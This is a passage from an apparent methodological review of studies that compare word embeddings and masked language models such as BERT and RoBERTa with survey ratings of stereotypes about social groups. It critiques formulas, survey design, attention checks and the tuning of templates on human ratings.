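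Spread explains only part of the differences in correlation. In the Mechanical Turk survey, the average ratings have a standard deviation of about 24 points for gender, 19 for class and 18 for race. Gender has the widest spread and the highest correlation in all three embeddings, as the formula predicts. But class and race have nearly the same spread, and Google News does better on race while the books do much better on class, so the text an embedding learns from must matter too. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that technical reports and scientific books contain fewer racial associations than news does. They had also converted the books to lower case, which left fewer word pairs for race, and they note that "black" and "white" pick up associations with colour unrelated to people.

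### Choosing the people and the questions

Joseph and Morgan studied identities, their term for words that name kinds of people, such as "doctor", "sister" or "thug". They start from an argument on CNN in April 2015, in which the presenter Erin Burnett defended calling protesters in Baltimore thugs and the city councilman Carl Stokes replied that they were children. The choice of label matters because people think of children as good and weak and of thugs as bad and powerful, and treat them accordingly.

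The 57 identities consist of nine sets of six, plus three chosen at random (principal, scientist and coach). Five sets come from areas of life: politics, family, law, medicine and business. Three cover gender, age, and race or ethnicity, and the ninth contains words for people whom respondents could be expected to dislike: thug, idiot, jerk, goon, punk and bully. All the identities had to be common words that mainly refer to people. The researchers excluded "suspect", for example, because it is more often a verb. They later dropped "police officer" from the analysis because not all the embeddings include two-word phrases.

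The researchers used answers from 247 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, after rejecting five who failed attention checks. Each person rated four randomly selected identities, so each identity received only about 15 ratings on each of the seventeen scales.

| What respondents rated | Form of the question | Scales |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | From "bad, awful" to "good, nice" | 1 |
| Potency | From "powerless, little" to "powerful, big" | 1 |
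| Activity | From "slow, quiet, inactive" to "fast, noisy, active" | 1 |
| Age | From baby to 100 or over | 1 |
| Gender | From "always male" to "always female" | 1 |
| Race | Estimated percentage who are White, Hispanic or Latino, Asian, Middle Eastern, and Black | 5 |
| Institutions | How far the identity brings to mind family, politics, justice, medicine, business, education and religion | 7 |

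The first three scales measure how good (evaluation), how strong and how lively something seems. They come from Charles Osgood's work on the semantic differential, in which these three dimensions accounted for much of the variation in people's ratings of words. The sociologist David Heise later used them to build affect control theory, which holds that people interpret events and choose their actions according to these shared feelings about the people involved, so they tend to help someone they see as good and weak. Osgood concluded in 1969 that the scales capture the emotional part of a word's meaning and miss much of the literal part. An evaluation rating can therefore show that people dislike thugs and bullies, but not what they think each does.

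This is presumably why Joseph and Morgan added the other fourteen scales. In a pilot, respondents were confused when asked what percentage of White people are White, so the researchers left out the race question for five racial and ethnic identities, and the gender question for man, woman, boy, girl, guy and lady. They kept the gender question for mother, father, sister, brother, son and daughter, although those answers also follow from the meanings of the words.

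Joseph and Morgan deliberately collected no demographic information about the 247 respondents, because they assumed that Americans share most such beliefs and that any American can report them. They compared their evaluation, potency and activity ratings with a 2015 survey by Lynn Smith-Lovin and Dawn Robinson, and most of the estimates overlapped closely. That is encouraging, but each identity received about 15 ratings, so the margins of error are wide and overlap is more likely.

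Without demographic data, nobody can weight the answers as Kozlowski's team did or check whether different groups of respondents hold different beliefs. Respondents guessed on average that 42.4% of thugs are Black, but there is no way to tell whether Black and White respondents gave similar answers. The only indication of who took part comes from a second sample that the researchers recruited on the same website for another task. That sample was 83% White, and 54% had at least a bachelor's degree.

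### From sliders to correlations

Joseph and Morgan tried many combinations of embedding, words for the two ends of each scale, and formula for placing an identity between them.

They used twelve publicly available embeddings, published between 2013 and 2019. These give each word a single fixed position, whatever sentence it appears in. Newer language models have since replaced them for most purposes, so the results describe an older generation of technology. Research comparing embeddings with surveys has continued, though not always about groups. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, for example, tests whether embeddings of questionnaire items reproduce the relations between personal values found in human answers. The embeddings explain 55% of the variation in how similar the value dimensions are to one another.

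Joseph and Morgan defined the ends of the scales using the words from the survey itself, longer lists built with a thesaurus, or lists from earlier studies. They calculated an identity's position using five published formulas and two hybrids. To see how three of the formulas work, suppose an embedding has only two numbers per word, with "powerful" at (1, 0), "powerless" at (0, 1) and "judge" at (0.8, 0.6).

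- Kozlowski's team draws a line from "powerless" to "powerful", which has the direction (1, −1), and takes the cosine of its angle with "judge". This is (0.8 − 0.6)/√2, or 0.14.
- Swinger and colleagues subtract the cosine between "judge" and "powerless" from the cosine between "judge" and "powerful": 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.
- Garg and colleagues subtract distances. "Judge" is 0.89 from "powerless" and 0.63 from "powerful", which gives 0.26.

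The first result is the second divided by √2. All the word vectors here have length 1, so this divisor is the same for every identity, and the two formulas must produce the same correlation with a survey. The third formula usually puts the identities in a similar order, so it is unsurprising that Joseph and Morgan found little difference between formulas.

They calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores and the average survey ratings for each scale and each combination of choices. They did the same for three existing sets of ratings: 287 occupations on gender, 195 national and occupational groups on personality, and 654 identities on evaluation, potency and activity. The correlation averaged 0.32 across everything they tried.

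This average includes some poor choices, such as embeddings with only 50 numbers per word, so a careful researcher should usually do better. To find out which choices mattered most, the researchers ran a regression that predicted the correlation from them. The wrong embedding could lower the correlation by as much as 0.35, though differences were smaller among those with 300 numbers per word. No embedding was best overall, and nine of the twelve had the highest correlation for at least one scale. The words chosen for the ends of the scale usually made little difference, except for gender, where the survey's own words lowered the correlation by around 0.5 compared with words such as "he" and "she".

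The scale mattered more than any of these choices, which led Joseph and Morgan to conclude that what researchers measure is more important than how they measure it. On average, the measures matched the survey ratings best for associations with institutions. They also did well on gender, but not on age or race, and did better on evaluation and potency than on activity.

They then checked whether the spread of the ratings could explain the differences between scales, as Kozlowski's team had found. Each scale's coefficient in the regression shows how accurately embeddings measured that scale with the other choices held constant. The correlation between these coefficients and the variance of the scales' survey averages was 0.91. This may be another reason Garg and colleagues found a much higher correlation for gender than for ethnicity.

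It doesn't follow that embeddings contain better information about gender than about race, because the formula above would produce a strong link between variance and correlation even if the errors were equally large on every scale. People may also write more clearly about the differences that matter most to them, which would make the errors smaller on those scales. Comparing the average size of the errors on each scale, in survey points, could separate these explanations. If scales with high variance also had smaller errors, the choice of identities would not fully explain their higher correlations.

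### Ranking one belief at a time

Joseph and Morgan also tested single beliefs, such as how old boys are, because a correlation for a whole scale doesn't show which beliefs an embedding gets right. They checked whether the embedding places boys above the identities that respondents considered younger and below those they considered older. To count only clear differences, they took each average rating plus or minus its standard error, a measure of how far the average could be off by chance, and left out any identity whose range overlapped with that of boys.

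The figures in this example are invented:

| Identity | Average age in survey | Standard error | Model score (higher = older) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler | 2 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| Kid | 9 | 1.5 | −0.18 |
| **Boy** | **10** | **1** | **−0.12** |
| Teenager | 16 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| Nurse | 38 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Judge | 57 | 2 | 0.21 |

The range for boys, 9 to 11, overlaps with the range for kids, 7.5 to 10.5, so that comparison doesn't count. The model correctly places toddlers below boys, and nurses and judges above them, but it wrongly places teenagers below boys. Three of the four comparisons are right, so the score for this belief is 75%.

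The average score over all beliefs in the new survey was 74.9%, where guessing would give 50%. It was 82.1% for the gender of occupations, 72.0% for the 654 identities and 71.4% for the personality ratings. A score of 75% means that three in four comparisons are right, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.5.

These scores are somewhat too favourable. For each scale, Joseph and Morgan picked the combination of embedding, words and formula that correlated best with the survey, then tested its rankings against the same survey. Even with a single word list, twelve embeddings and seven formulas give 84 combinations, and some would do well by luck.

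A rough calculation shows how much luck could contribute. With 56 identities, the correlation of a worthless measure varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.13. Because the formulas give such similar results, the 84 combinations are closer to 12 independent attempts than to 84. The best of 12 worthless measures would have a correlation of about 0.22 on average and would rank about 57% of pairs correctly. Luck can therefore add several points to the score, especially on scales where embeddings do badly, but it can't turn a worthless measure into one that scores 75%.

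Researchers often use embeddings because no survey exists, for example when they study the past. Without ratings, they can't tell which combination is best, and no embedding was best for every scale, so they should expect a score below 74.9%. Choosing the combination on half of the identities and testing it on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

Joseph and Morgan also examined what makes a belief easy to rank, considering how much respondents disagreed, how common the word is, how many meanings it has, and how far the average rating lies from the middle of the scale. Together these factors explained about 32% of the variation in ranking accuracy in the new survey. Only distance from the middle helped explain accuracy consistently across all four datasets, and rankings were almost perfect for the most extreme beliefs. On the scale for Black, for example, the embedding ranked thugs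 and criminals without error but did worse on liberals. The researchers don't know why extreme beliefs are easier to rank.

However, extreme beliefs are inherently easier to rank. An identity near the end of a scale has fewer close neighbours than one in the middle, so a moderate error is less likely to change its order relative to the others. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve, and a measure correlates with them at 0.7 and has equally large errors for every identity. It would rank an identity in the middle correctly against about 69% of the others, and an identity two standard deviations from the middle against about 88%. Leaving out comparisons that are too close to call narrows this gap but doesn't close it. The results therefore show only that errors affect the ranking of extreme beliefs less, not that embeddings measure those beliefs more precisely.

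Joseph and Morgan suggest that researchers may be safest studying only the most extreme results from embeddings. But they tested beliefs that were extreme in the survey, and a researcher without a survey can see only which scores are extreme in the embedding. The same identities will often be extreme in both when the two agree well, but on a scale where the correlation is low, an extreme embedding score may just be a large error.

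### Which beliefs do people use to label others?

Variance shows how much the ratings on a scale differ between identities, but not whether the scale matters in everyday judgements. To find out which scales do, Joseph and Morgan gave a separate labelling task to 402 other Mechanical Turk workers. Each answered 40 questions about which of four identities was most likely either to describe the same person as a given identity, such as a mother, or to be seen with that person. Respondents could also say that all four were equally likely or unlikely, which they did 40.3% of the time. The researchers discarded these answers and analysed the remaining 9,597.

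The researchers used the first survey to calculate how far apart each pair of identities was on each of the seventeen scales, and estimated how these distances affected people's choices. Respondents rarely thought that the same person would have one identity that seems good and another that seems bad, but they did expect powerful people to be seen with less powerful ones. The researchers measured each scale's importance by the strength of such effects. The scales with more varied ratings, which embeddings also measured more accurately, tended to be more important. They conclude that embeddings are most likely to match surveys on the beliefs that people use to label others.

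This is a useful addition because the labelling answers come from different people and a different kind of question, but both tasks used the same 57 identities. The list includes six family words and six gender words, so gender settles some of the labelling questions by definition. A mother, for example, can't be someone's son. These words also increase the variance of the gender ratings. With another list, other scales might have seemed important and easy to measure.

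### Is 20% a sensible baseline for race?

Each of the five sliders in the race question started at 20%. Joseph and Morgan also use 20% as the baseline for equal representation of the five races, and report that respondents thought every identity was more White than "expected by chance".

But White people make up much more than a fifth of the United States. In the 2017 Census data that Kozlowski and colleagues used for their weights, 78% of people were White, 12.5% were African American, and about 16% were Hispanic. The Hispanic category overlaps with the others in the Census but was separate in the survey. Even if every Hispanic person were also White, other White people would still make up about 62% of the population. A respondent who thought race had nothing to do with being a nurse should therefore answer at least 62% White and about 12.5% Black. An average answer of 50% White for some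 identity would be far above the 20% baseline, but respondents would still be describing that group as less White than the country.

The population share is a better baseline for the Black estimates too. The 42.4% estimate for thugs is about twice the 20% baseline but more than three times the Black share of the population. The 47.3% estimate for criminals is nearly four times that share. Neither baseline shows how much of an estimate is stereotype, because the estimates may also reflect what respondents know about these people.

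The baseline has no effect on the correlations, but the starting position of the sliders might. A respondent who doesn't know what percentage of dentists are Middle Eastern can leave the slider where it is or move it only a little. If many people do this, the averages for different identities cluster around 20%, and the low variance reduces the correlation with any embedding. Part of the poor result for race could therefore come from the question's design. Starting the sliders at random positions for different respondents would show the size of this effect.

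### How the choice of identities changes the result

The clearest evidence that the choice of identities matters comes from a 2016 embedding that was meant to have no gender bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the direction from "he" to "she" from words that should be neutral, such as occupations. Joseph and Morgan measured how well the remaining gender scores correlated with human beliefs about gender. The correlation was 0.05 and not significant for the occupations from the earlier study, which suggests that the method worked, but it was 0.4 and significant for the identities from their own survey.

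They take this as a warning that researchers have tested such methods too narrowly, mostly on occupations. But the correlation may instead come from words that refer to one gender by definition, such as "mother" and "brother", which the method is designed to leave unchanged. The new survey includes six family words of this kind, and respondents put them at the two ends of the gender scale. These six words alone could produce a correlation of 0.4, even if the method had removed every gender stereotype from the rest. Recalculating the correlation without them would show whether any bias remains.

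The warning still seems right. Joseph and Morgan point out that the NumberBatch embedding had come out best in an earlier comparison of gender bias, but was the only one of the twelve whose scores consistently correlated highly with beliefs about age. They also accept that their ranking of scales depends on the identities they chose. If those identities had differed strongly in race but little in gender, they write, race might have been the scale that embeddings measured well.

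## Twenty-five groups rated on sixteen trait pairs

Joseph and Morgan's results depended heavily on which identities and scales they picked. Cao and colleagues took their scales from a social psychology model based on how Americans themselves tell groups apart. They had people rate 25 groups on those scales and compared the average ratings with scores from BERT and RoBERTa, two masked language models released in 2018 and 2019. Both models are many generations out of date, but the study's appendix has enough numbers to show how much of the agreement between the models' scores and the human ratings came from tuning the measure on human ratings.

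### Where the trait pairs come from

Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016) objected in *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups* that most earlier studies asked respondents only about warmth and competence, so those studies could not have found any other dimension. They wanted to find the dimensions people use when nobody suggests any. *Good is generally more alike than bad in the information ecology* (Koch, 2016) describes the first of their seven studies in full.

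First, 213 Americans each named forty social groups. Eighty groups appeared on more than 10% of the lists, from Whites and Democrats down to rednecks and the Tea Party. Another 843 people then each saw 80 random pairs from the 3,160 possible and judged how dissimilar the two groups in each pair were, using whatever criteria they liked. Multidimensional scaling turned the average judgements into a map on which dissimilar groups lie far apart.

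To interpret the map, the researchers had 620 more people rate all 80 groups, each person on one of 24 trait pairs. They dropped eight pairs that didn't fit clearly into any of three clusters, including incompetent–competent and unfriendly–friendly, and kept the other sixteen.

| Agency | Beliefs | Communion |
|---|---|---|
| poor–wealthy | religious–science-oriented | cold–warm |
| unconfident–confident | conservative–liberal | dishonest–sincere |
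| powerless–powerful | conventional–alternative | egoistic–altruistic |
| unassertive–competitive | traditional–modern | untrustworthy–trustworthy |
| low status–high status | | threatening–benevolent |
| dominated–dominating | | repellent–likable |

A group's position on the two-dimensional map predicted its ratings on beliefs (a correlation of 0.90) and agency (0.72) much better than its rating on communion (0.23). Communion ratings tended to be higher near the middle of the map, so people saw groups with average status and beliefs as warmer than managers, homeless people or punks. Koch and colleagues conclude that people tell groups apart by agency and beliefs, and that communion follows from the two, though other psychologists dispute this. If Koch and colleagues are right, the six communion pairs describe something people do not primarily use to distinguish groups.

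### The survey

Cao and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and offered $2 for about ten minutes. Each question began "As viewed by American society, (while my own opinions may differ), how" and then named a trait pair and a group. Participants answered on a slider from 0 to 100. Koch's raters had judged what the groups were like, so the instruction to report society's view was new. A few participants commented that they felt unqualified to speak for others.

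The survey layout also changed. Koch's raters saw all 80 groups on one screen and placed them on a single scale, so they compared groups directly. Cao's respondents rated one group per page on all sixteen pairs and couldn't go back. That makes it easier to compare traits consistently within a group, such as men's confidence and warmth, than to compare groups on the same trait. A respondent rating men's confidence may have rated veterans three pages earlier or not at all.

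The respondents came from 26 states, with 63.3% of them in California, New York, Texas or Florida. Men and women were about equally represented, and the racial make-up was close to the census. But over 96% were aged 40 or under, so the data reflect how younger adults think American society sees each group. Practically every rating of elderly people, one of the 25 groups, comes from someone outside that group. *Mapping the Content of Asian Stereotypes in the United States* uses a more representative sample of about 4,700 people, with quotas matched to key US demographics.

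### What does a consistency rule select for?

Participants had to pass three checks. After rating the first group, they had to name it. After the second, they had to recall one trait they had marked high and one they had marked low. The fifth and last group repeated one of the first four, and the researchers excluded anyone whose two sets of answers agreed less than 80%.

Of 247 participants, 133 passed the checks and 114 (46%) did not, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign that such checks are important. The first two checks catch people who click through without reading. The third is harder to interpret, because someone can read every question carefully and still have no settled idea of how society sees a group such as Mormons.

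The researchers don't explain how they calculated agreement on a slider. If they counted how often both answers fell on the same side of 50, a respondent needed 13 matches out of 16 to pass. Someone whose answers average 5 points from the middle on every trait pair, and vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, would then match 57% of the time and pass about 4% of the time. An equally careful person with the same random variation, but whose answers average 20 points from the middle, would match 96% of the time and almost always pass.

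This version of the rule would keep people who report strong stereotypes and drop people who report mild ones. The averages would be further from 50 than if all attentive respondents were included, and a wider spread tends to raise the correlation with any model. A rule that counted answers within ten points of each other as matching would depend less on strength of opinion. Under either rule, someone who drags every slider to the same end would pass the third check, because it measures only whether answers stay the same for a few minutes.

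Publishing the averages with and without the third check would show how much the check matters. Each group has 20 accepted sets of ratings, slightly more than the 15 or so per identity in Joseph and Morgan's survey. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 20 answers has a standard error of about 5.6 points, which is enough to swap the order of many neighbouring traits.

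### Three scores for a masked model

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, introduced the **increased log probability score**. They hid the group word and kept the trait or occupation visible:

association = log [ P(he | "___ is a programmer") / P(he | "___ is a ___") ]

Cao and colleagues do the reverse and hide the trait, using the formula given in the opening section. If all of a model's probabilities came from one consistent distribution, both versions would give the same number, which measures how much more often the group and trait occur together than chance would predict. But training a masked model doesn't force its predictions for different gaps to be consistent with each other, so the two versions can give different numbers.

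The original evidence for the score also came from a much easier task than ordering sixteen traits correctly for each of 25 groups. Kurita and colleagues tested BERT for five associations already known from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words, such as flowers with pleasant things or men with careers. Their score detected all five at the 1% significance level, while a test based on cosines detected none. This is good evidence that the score detects a bias when there is one.

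BERT and RoBERTa split some long words into pieces, and the existing code used only the first or last piece. Cao's team wrote a corrected version, ILPS⋆, which multiplies the probabilities of successive pieces. If "unassertive" were split into "un", "assert" and "ive", with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, each given the pieces before it, the whole word would have a probability of 0.01.

The **contextualized embedding association test**, by Wei Guo and Aylin Caliskan, uses positions in space instead of probabilities. In a model like BERT, a word's position changes with the sentence around it, so the test samples 1,000 sentences from Reddit for each word. The original version compares two sets of groups, such as men and women. Cao and colleagues adapted it to score one group at a time:

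association = [ mean cosine with "powerful" − mean cosine with "powerless" ] / standard deviation of all the cosines

A group with mean cosines of 0.32 and 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 1.2. Four of the 25 groups, including Hispanic and Asian people, have no score because their names did not occur in the Reddit data.

The third score is the team's own **sensitivity test**. To fill a gap, a masked model first computes a list of numbers, *h*, that represents the gap in its sentence. Its last layer then multiplies *h* by a separate set of weights for each word in the vocabulary, and the word with the highest result is the model's top guess. The test finds the smallest change to these weights that would put a given trait on top by a margin of 1, and compares it with the change needed when the group is hidden:

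association = −log [ change needed with the group named / change needed with the group hidden ]

Suppose the trait's result is 3, the top word's is 5, and all other words' are much lower. The smallest sufficient change raises the trait's result by 1.5 and lowers the top word's by 1.5. The size of a change is the sum of the squared changes in the weights, which here is 2 × 1.5² divided by the squared length of *h*. If that squared length is 9, the size is 0.5. If the change needed with the group hidden has size 1.0, the association is −log 0.5, or 0.69.

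Cao and colleagues designed the test this way because equal probabilities can differ in how easily further training would change them. A model may give "competent" a low probability for blind people because its training data contains little about them, and "kind" a low probability for men despite a great deal of data about them. A few more examples might change the first probability but not the second. The idea is sensible, but the test measures distance in the weights, and the team didn't check whether that distance reflects the amount of training data about a group.

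All these scores come from an earlier period of research. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) write that recent models have saturated the well-known bias tests, in which models mostly recognise stereotypes or complete template sentences. They instead analysed more than 650,000 stories by 23 models. The sensitivity test also requires access to a model's last layer, which companies with closed models don't publish.

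### How well the scores agree with the ratings

The best combination was RoBERTa with the sensitivity test, which reached a Kendall's tau of 0.199. Cao and colleagues adopted bands in which a tau of 0.10 to 0.19 is weak, 0.20 to 0.29 is moderate, and anything higher is strong. Their best result reaches the moderate band only if rounded up, and the other seven combinations fall clearly below it, though they describe the agreement as moderate.

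Sources differ on how to label a correlation of this size. UNCW's *two basic statistics* calls 0.10 to 0.25 moderate, while Social Science Statistics' *kendall tau* calls 0.10 to 0.30 weak. The University of Toronto's *Contingency Table Analysis* describes all such thresholds as "fairly arbitrary". Converting the coefficient to a percentage is more informative. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.199 means that the model and the survey rank about 60% of pairs of items in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing.

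The coefficient mixes comparisons between traits with comparisons between groups, and the two can differ a lot. The appendix prints White respondents' average ratings of women, men, White people and Black people, and they rated all four groups as more competitive than altruistic. A measure that always ranks "competitive" above "altruistic" would get that comparison right four times without distinguishing between the groups. However, dividing by the hidden-group probability removes some of a model's general preference for certain words, which could lower the agreement. Calculating a separate correlation across groups for each trait pair would avoid mixing the two kinds of comparison, and is also necessary for finding out which groups a model treats as less powerful.

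The appendix breaks the results down by group. For the best combination, tau is 0.700 for elderly people, 0.483 for Hispanic people, −0.033 for White people and −0.083 for Mormons. With only sixteen trait pairs, chance alone gives tau a standard deviation of about 0.18, so most of the 25 coefficients can't be distinguished from zero. Only four are more than two standard deviations above zero.

A breakdown by dimension would also be useful, because a single figure can hide differences between dimensions. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), a study of children's stories written by language models, compared word-list measures with human judgements of the stories. The rank correlation was 0.672 for communion but only 0.249 for agency, and the confidence interval for agency included zero.

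**Precision at 3** measures agreement on only the strongest associations. For each group, the researchers took the three trait pairs the model scored highest and checked how many had a human average above 50. They then checked how many of the three lowest-scoring pairs had a human average below 50, and averaged the two fractions. The best score was 0.653, which RoBERTa reached with both the sensitivity test and ILPS⋆. Cao and colleagues interpret this to mean that about two of the model's top three associations agree with people.

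Random picks score 0.5, so 0.653 is less impressive than it sounds. Over all 25 groups, it corresponds to about 98 correct picks out of 150, against 75 expected by chance. For example, White respondents rated women above 50 on 13 of the 16 pairs. If those were the full averages, random picks would be right 81% of the time at the top and 19% at the bottom, and these two rates always average 50%. The best combination scored 1.00 at the top and 0.00 at the bottom for women, so it did no better than chance for them.

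### Choosing templates by their fit

The scores for RoBERTa and BERT also depend on the sentence around the blank. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) had already warned that a template's wording shifts BERT's probabilities. Cao and colleagues listed variations such as "Most [group] are ___", "Why are [group] ___?" and "People believe that [group] are ___", about 34 if every combination is counted.

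To choose among the templates, the researchers ran a pilot with four groups (Asian people, Black people, Hispanic people and immigrants) and five respondents per group. They treated the average ratings as "ground truth" and kept the one or two templates with the highest tau for each combination of model and score. They kept no more than two to avoid overfitting, or fitting the quirks of a small sample. The contextualized embedding test (CEAT in the table) uses no templates. The other rows show the increased log probability score (ILPS), its corrected version and the sensitivity test (SeT).

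| Model and score | Pilot | All 25 groups | Without the pilot groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ILPS | 0.280 | 0.169 | 0.142 |
| RoBERTa, ILPS⋆ | 0.258 | 0.175 | 0.173 |
| RoBERTa, SeT | 0.253 | 0.199 | 0.174 |
| RoBERTa, CEAT | – | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| BERT, ILPS | 0.215 | 0.094 | 0.071 |
| BERT, ILPS⋆ | 0.123 | 0.015 | −0.007 |
| BERT, SeT | 0.214 | 0.116 | 0.093 |
| BERT, CEAT | – | 0.111 | 0.123 |

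The scores for all six tuned combinations fell from the pilot to the full data, and fell further without the pilot groups. The score for CEAT, the untuned test, rose slightly. One would expect this if tuning had inflated the scores, but CEAT is a weak comparison because it has no scores for two of the four pilot groups.

Chance could account for much of the pilot result. Four groups and sixteen trait pairs give 64 average ratings, and tau for a measure unrelated to those ratings would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The best of 34 independent templates of this kind would score about 0.18. Real templates resemble each other, so the figure for them is lower, but a pilot score of 0.25 clearly overstates how well a template would do on new groups.

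The last column also undermines the claim that the sensitivity test is the best measure. On RoBERTa with all 25 groups, the sensitivity test scores 0.199 and ILPS⋆ scores 0.175. Without the pilot groups, the scores are 0.174 and 0.173. The average group-level tau for the sensitivity test is 0.35 over the four pilot groups and 0.17 over the other 21. On BERT, the untuned test comes out ahead. The simplest conclusion is that the sensitivity test and ILPS⋆ agree with the survey about equally well on RoBERTa, and only weakly by the team's own bands.

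Tuning on human ratings is reasonable if the result is then tested on other ratings, and Cao and colleagues deserve credit for printing the figures needed for that test. Joseph and Morgan chose their best combinations on the same survey they used to test them and had no comparable figures. The fairer number to quote is 0.174, which appears only in the appendix. It still slightly overstates performance because it is the highest of eight results on the same ratings.

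Choosing templates by fit also affects what a score means. One template selected for BERT was "[Group] should be ___", which describes how people ought to be, whereas respondents had rated how society sees each group. The template might still pick up the right associations, but it was preferred only because it matched twenty people's answers about four groups.

Researchers make similar choices with newer models. In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025), researchers looked for a chat model to rate the warmth and competence expressed in other models' reasoning. Two annotators labelled 300 examples, and the researchers kept only those with identical labels as the gold standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched these labels best. Dropping the disputed examples probably makes Gemini look more accurate than it would be on all 300, because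 disputed examples are likely to be harder.

### Paired identities

Most people belong to several of these groups at once, and the stereotype of a combination may differ from the stereotype of either group alone. Following the literature on intersectionality, Cao and colleagues give the example that Black women are commonly stereotyped in America as "welfare queens" and Black men as "criminal". They used RoBERTa and the sensitivity test to score pairs of groups such as "Catholic teenager", leaving out impossible ones such as "teenage elderly person".

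A pair's trait scores had an average tau of 0.56 with those of the component they resembled more. Swapping the order, as in "teenage Catholic person", gave an average tau of 0.69 between the two versions, so word order made a modest difference. Age and political party tended to dominate the other component, while race and nationality tended to be dominated by it. The result for race surprised the researchers because of claims in the literature that people identify with their race before their other identities.

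To find traits that belong only to the combination, they subtracted the higher of the two component scores from the pair's score:

emergent association = S(pair, trait) − max [ S(first, trait), S(second, trait) ]

The largest value was for Jamaican mechanics and "trustworthy". The pair scored 0.061 and the higher of its components scored −0.045, a difference of 0.106. But nearly every nationality combined with "mechanic" came out as trustworthy and likable, and nearly every nationality combined with "autistic" came out as egotistic. Cao and colleagues found that "mechanic" and "autistic" score low on these traits alone and that adding a nationality raises the scores to about average, so the result for Jamaican mechanics probably does not reflect a stereotype about them.

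The survey had no ratings of paired identities, so Cao's team used a 2013 study in which Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau collected the traits people associate with combinations of race and gender. The answers Koch cites include "have an attitude" for Black women and "quiet" for Middle Eastern women, which aren't among the sixteen pairs. The team therefore sorted the traits into the dimensions of the agency–beliefs–communion model and checked whether RoBERTa's emergent traits matched.

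Precision is the share of the model's matches that appear in the human data, and recall is the share of the human data that the model finds.

Precision was 0.83 and recall 0.65, where random guessing gives 0.72 and 0.50. Chance precision is high because about 72 of every 100 candidate matches were correct. The model found about 47 of those 72 and also flagged about 10 of the 28 incorrect ones. It therefore flagged correct matches at a higher rate than incorrect ones, but flagging every candidate would have given a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.72. Cao and colleagues call the result better than guessing but far from perfect, which seems right.

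Direct ratings of paired groups would be a better test, and they are feasible. *Mapping the Content of Asian Stereotypes in the United States* breaks down stereotypes of Asian people by ethnicity, gender, income and birthplace. The 25 groups in Cao's survey form 300 pairs, though some are impossible combinations. If each pair received 20 ratings, each person rated four pairs, and participants failed the checks at the same rate as in Cao's survey, rating all 300 pairs would take about 2,800 participants and cost about $5,600 in payments at the 2022 rate.

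### What an average conceals

Every comparison in this study uses the average of about 20 answers, and very different sets of answers can have the same average.

| Answers from 20 respondents | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All answer 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Ten answer 0, ten answer 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All answer 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Sixteen answer 50, four answer 100 | 60 | 20 |

In the first row everyone places the group in the middle, and in the second nobody does. The third row could be a mild stereotype that everyone reports, and the fourth a strong one that a fifth of respondents report. Cao and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn that the averages don't represent what any single person would say. They add that respondents may picture different people when they rate the same group, since only some may think of straight white men when rating "men".

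Koch gives the usual argument that averaging filters out individual quirks and leaves the view people share. This works when respondents hold roughly the same stereotype and differ only by random error, but not when they fall into two camps. On the scale from low to high status, White respondents in Cao's survey gave Black people an average of 25.5, while Black respondents gave them 49.3. A combined average would fall between the two and might describe neither camp. These figures rest on very few people, though. The Black respondents' averages for men are whole numbers on all sixteen scales, which suggests that they come from a single person.

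Model scores lose information in a similar way, although comparing them with survey averages may be fair if a model's score could be seen as an average over everything in its training text about a group. Suppose that naming a group raises the log probability of both "powerful" and "powerless" by 0.7. The difference between the two increases is zero, as it would be if naming the group changed neither probability. The two words could be scored separately for the model, but a survey slider from "powerless" to "powerful" provides no separate ratings to compare with those scores. That comparison would require a survey with one scale for each word, and a published spread of answers alongside each average.

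## Rating scales compared with free descriptions of groups

A rating in the middle of a slider from "powerless" to "powerful" doesn't show whether people think about power at all when they think of that group. Researchers can find out by letting respondents describe the group in their own words before they see any scale. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2022) did this with 400 Americans in *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model*. Other researchers have since used the ratings from this study as a gold standard for measures of text, and free descriptions from a later study in the same article as a baseline for chat models.

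### Six characteristics, then the scales

The respondents came from Mechanical Turk. Each saw six of 43 groups, such as vegans, CEOs, Christians and homeless people, and typed six characteristics for each group, of one or two words each. The instructions were to type anything that came to mind, even if they did not believe it. They then saw the same groups again and rated how society views them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), on two words for each of six dimensions.

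On the rating scales, respondents are told to report how society views a group, while in the free-description task they give whatever comes to mind, which could be society's view or their own. Where the results disagree, this difference in instructions may be part of the reason.

The first task produced about 14,000 answers. The researchers turned them into numbers using stereotype content dictionaries, which are lists of words sorted by topic. They had built the lists from words in earlier psychological research and added related words from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. A word can be in more than one dictionary, and for some dimensions the dictionaries also record whether a word is at the high or low end.

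| Dimension | Words on the rating scale | Share of free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | trustworthy, honest | 18.5% |
| Sociability | friendly, sociable | 16.2% |
| Ability | competent, skilled | 15.7% |
| Assertiveness | confident, assertive | 14.1% |
| Status | wealthy, high-status | 9.0% |
| Beliefs | traditional, conservative | 4.2% |

Morality and Sociability together make up warmth, and Ability and Assertiveness make up competence. These four were the most common topics, which supports the stereotype content model. But people also mentioned much that none of the six scales covers, including emotions (9.3%), appearance (7%), health (4.8%) and how unusual a group is (3.1%). The remaining 13.5% of answers, such as "Mr. Rogers" and "meow", were not in any dictionary.

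### Doctors, nurses and the two properties of a stereotype

Nicolas and colleagues use free descriptions to separate two properties that a rating scale conflates. Direction is whether people see a group as high or low on a dimension. Representativeness is how much of what people say about the group concerns that dimension, whether they describe the group as high or low on it.

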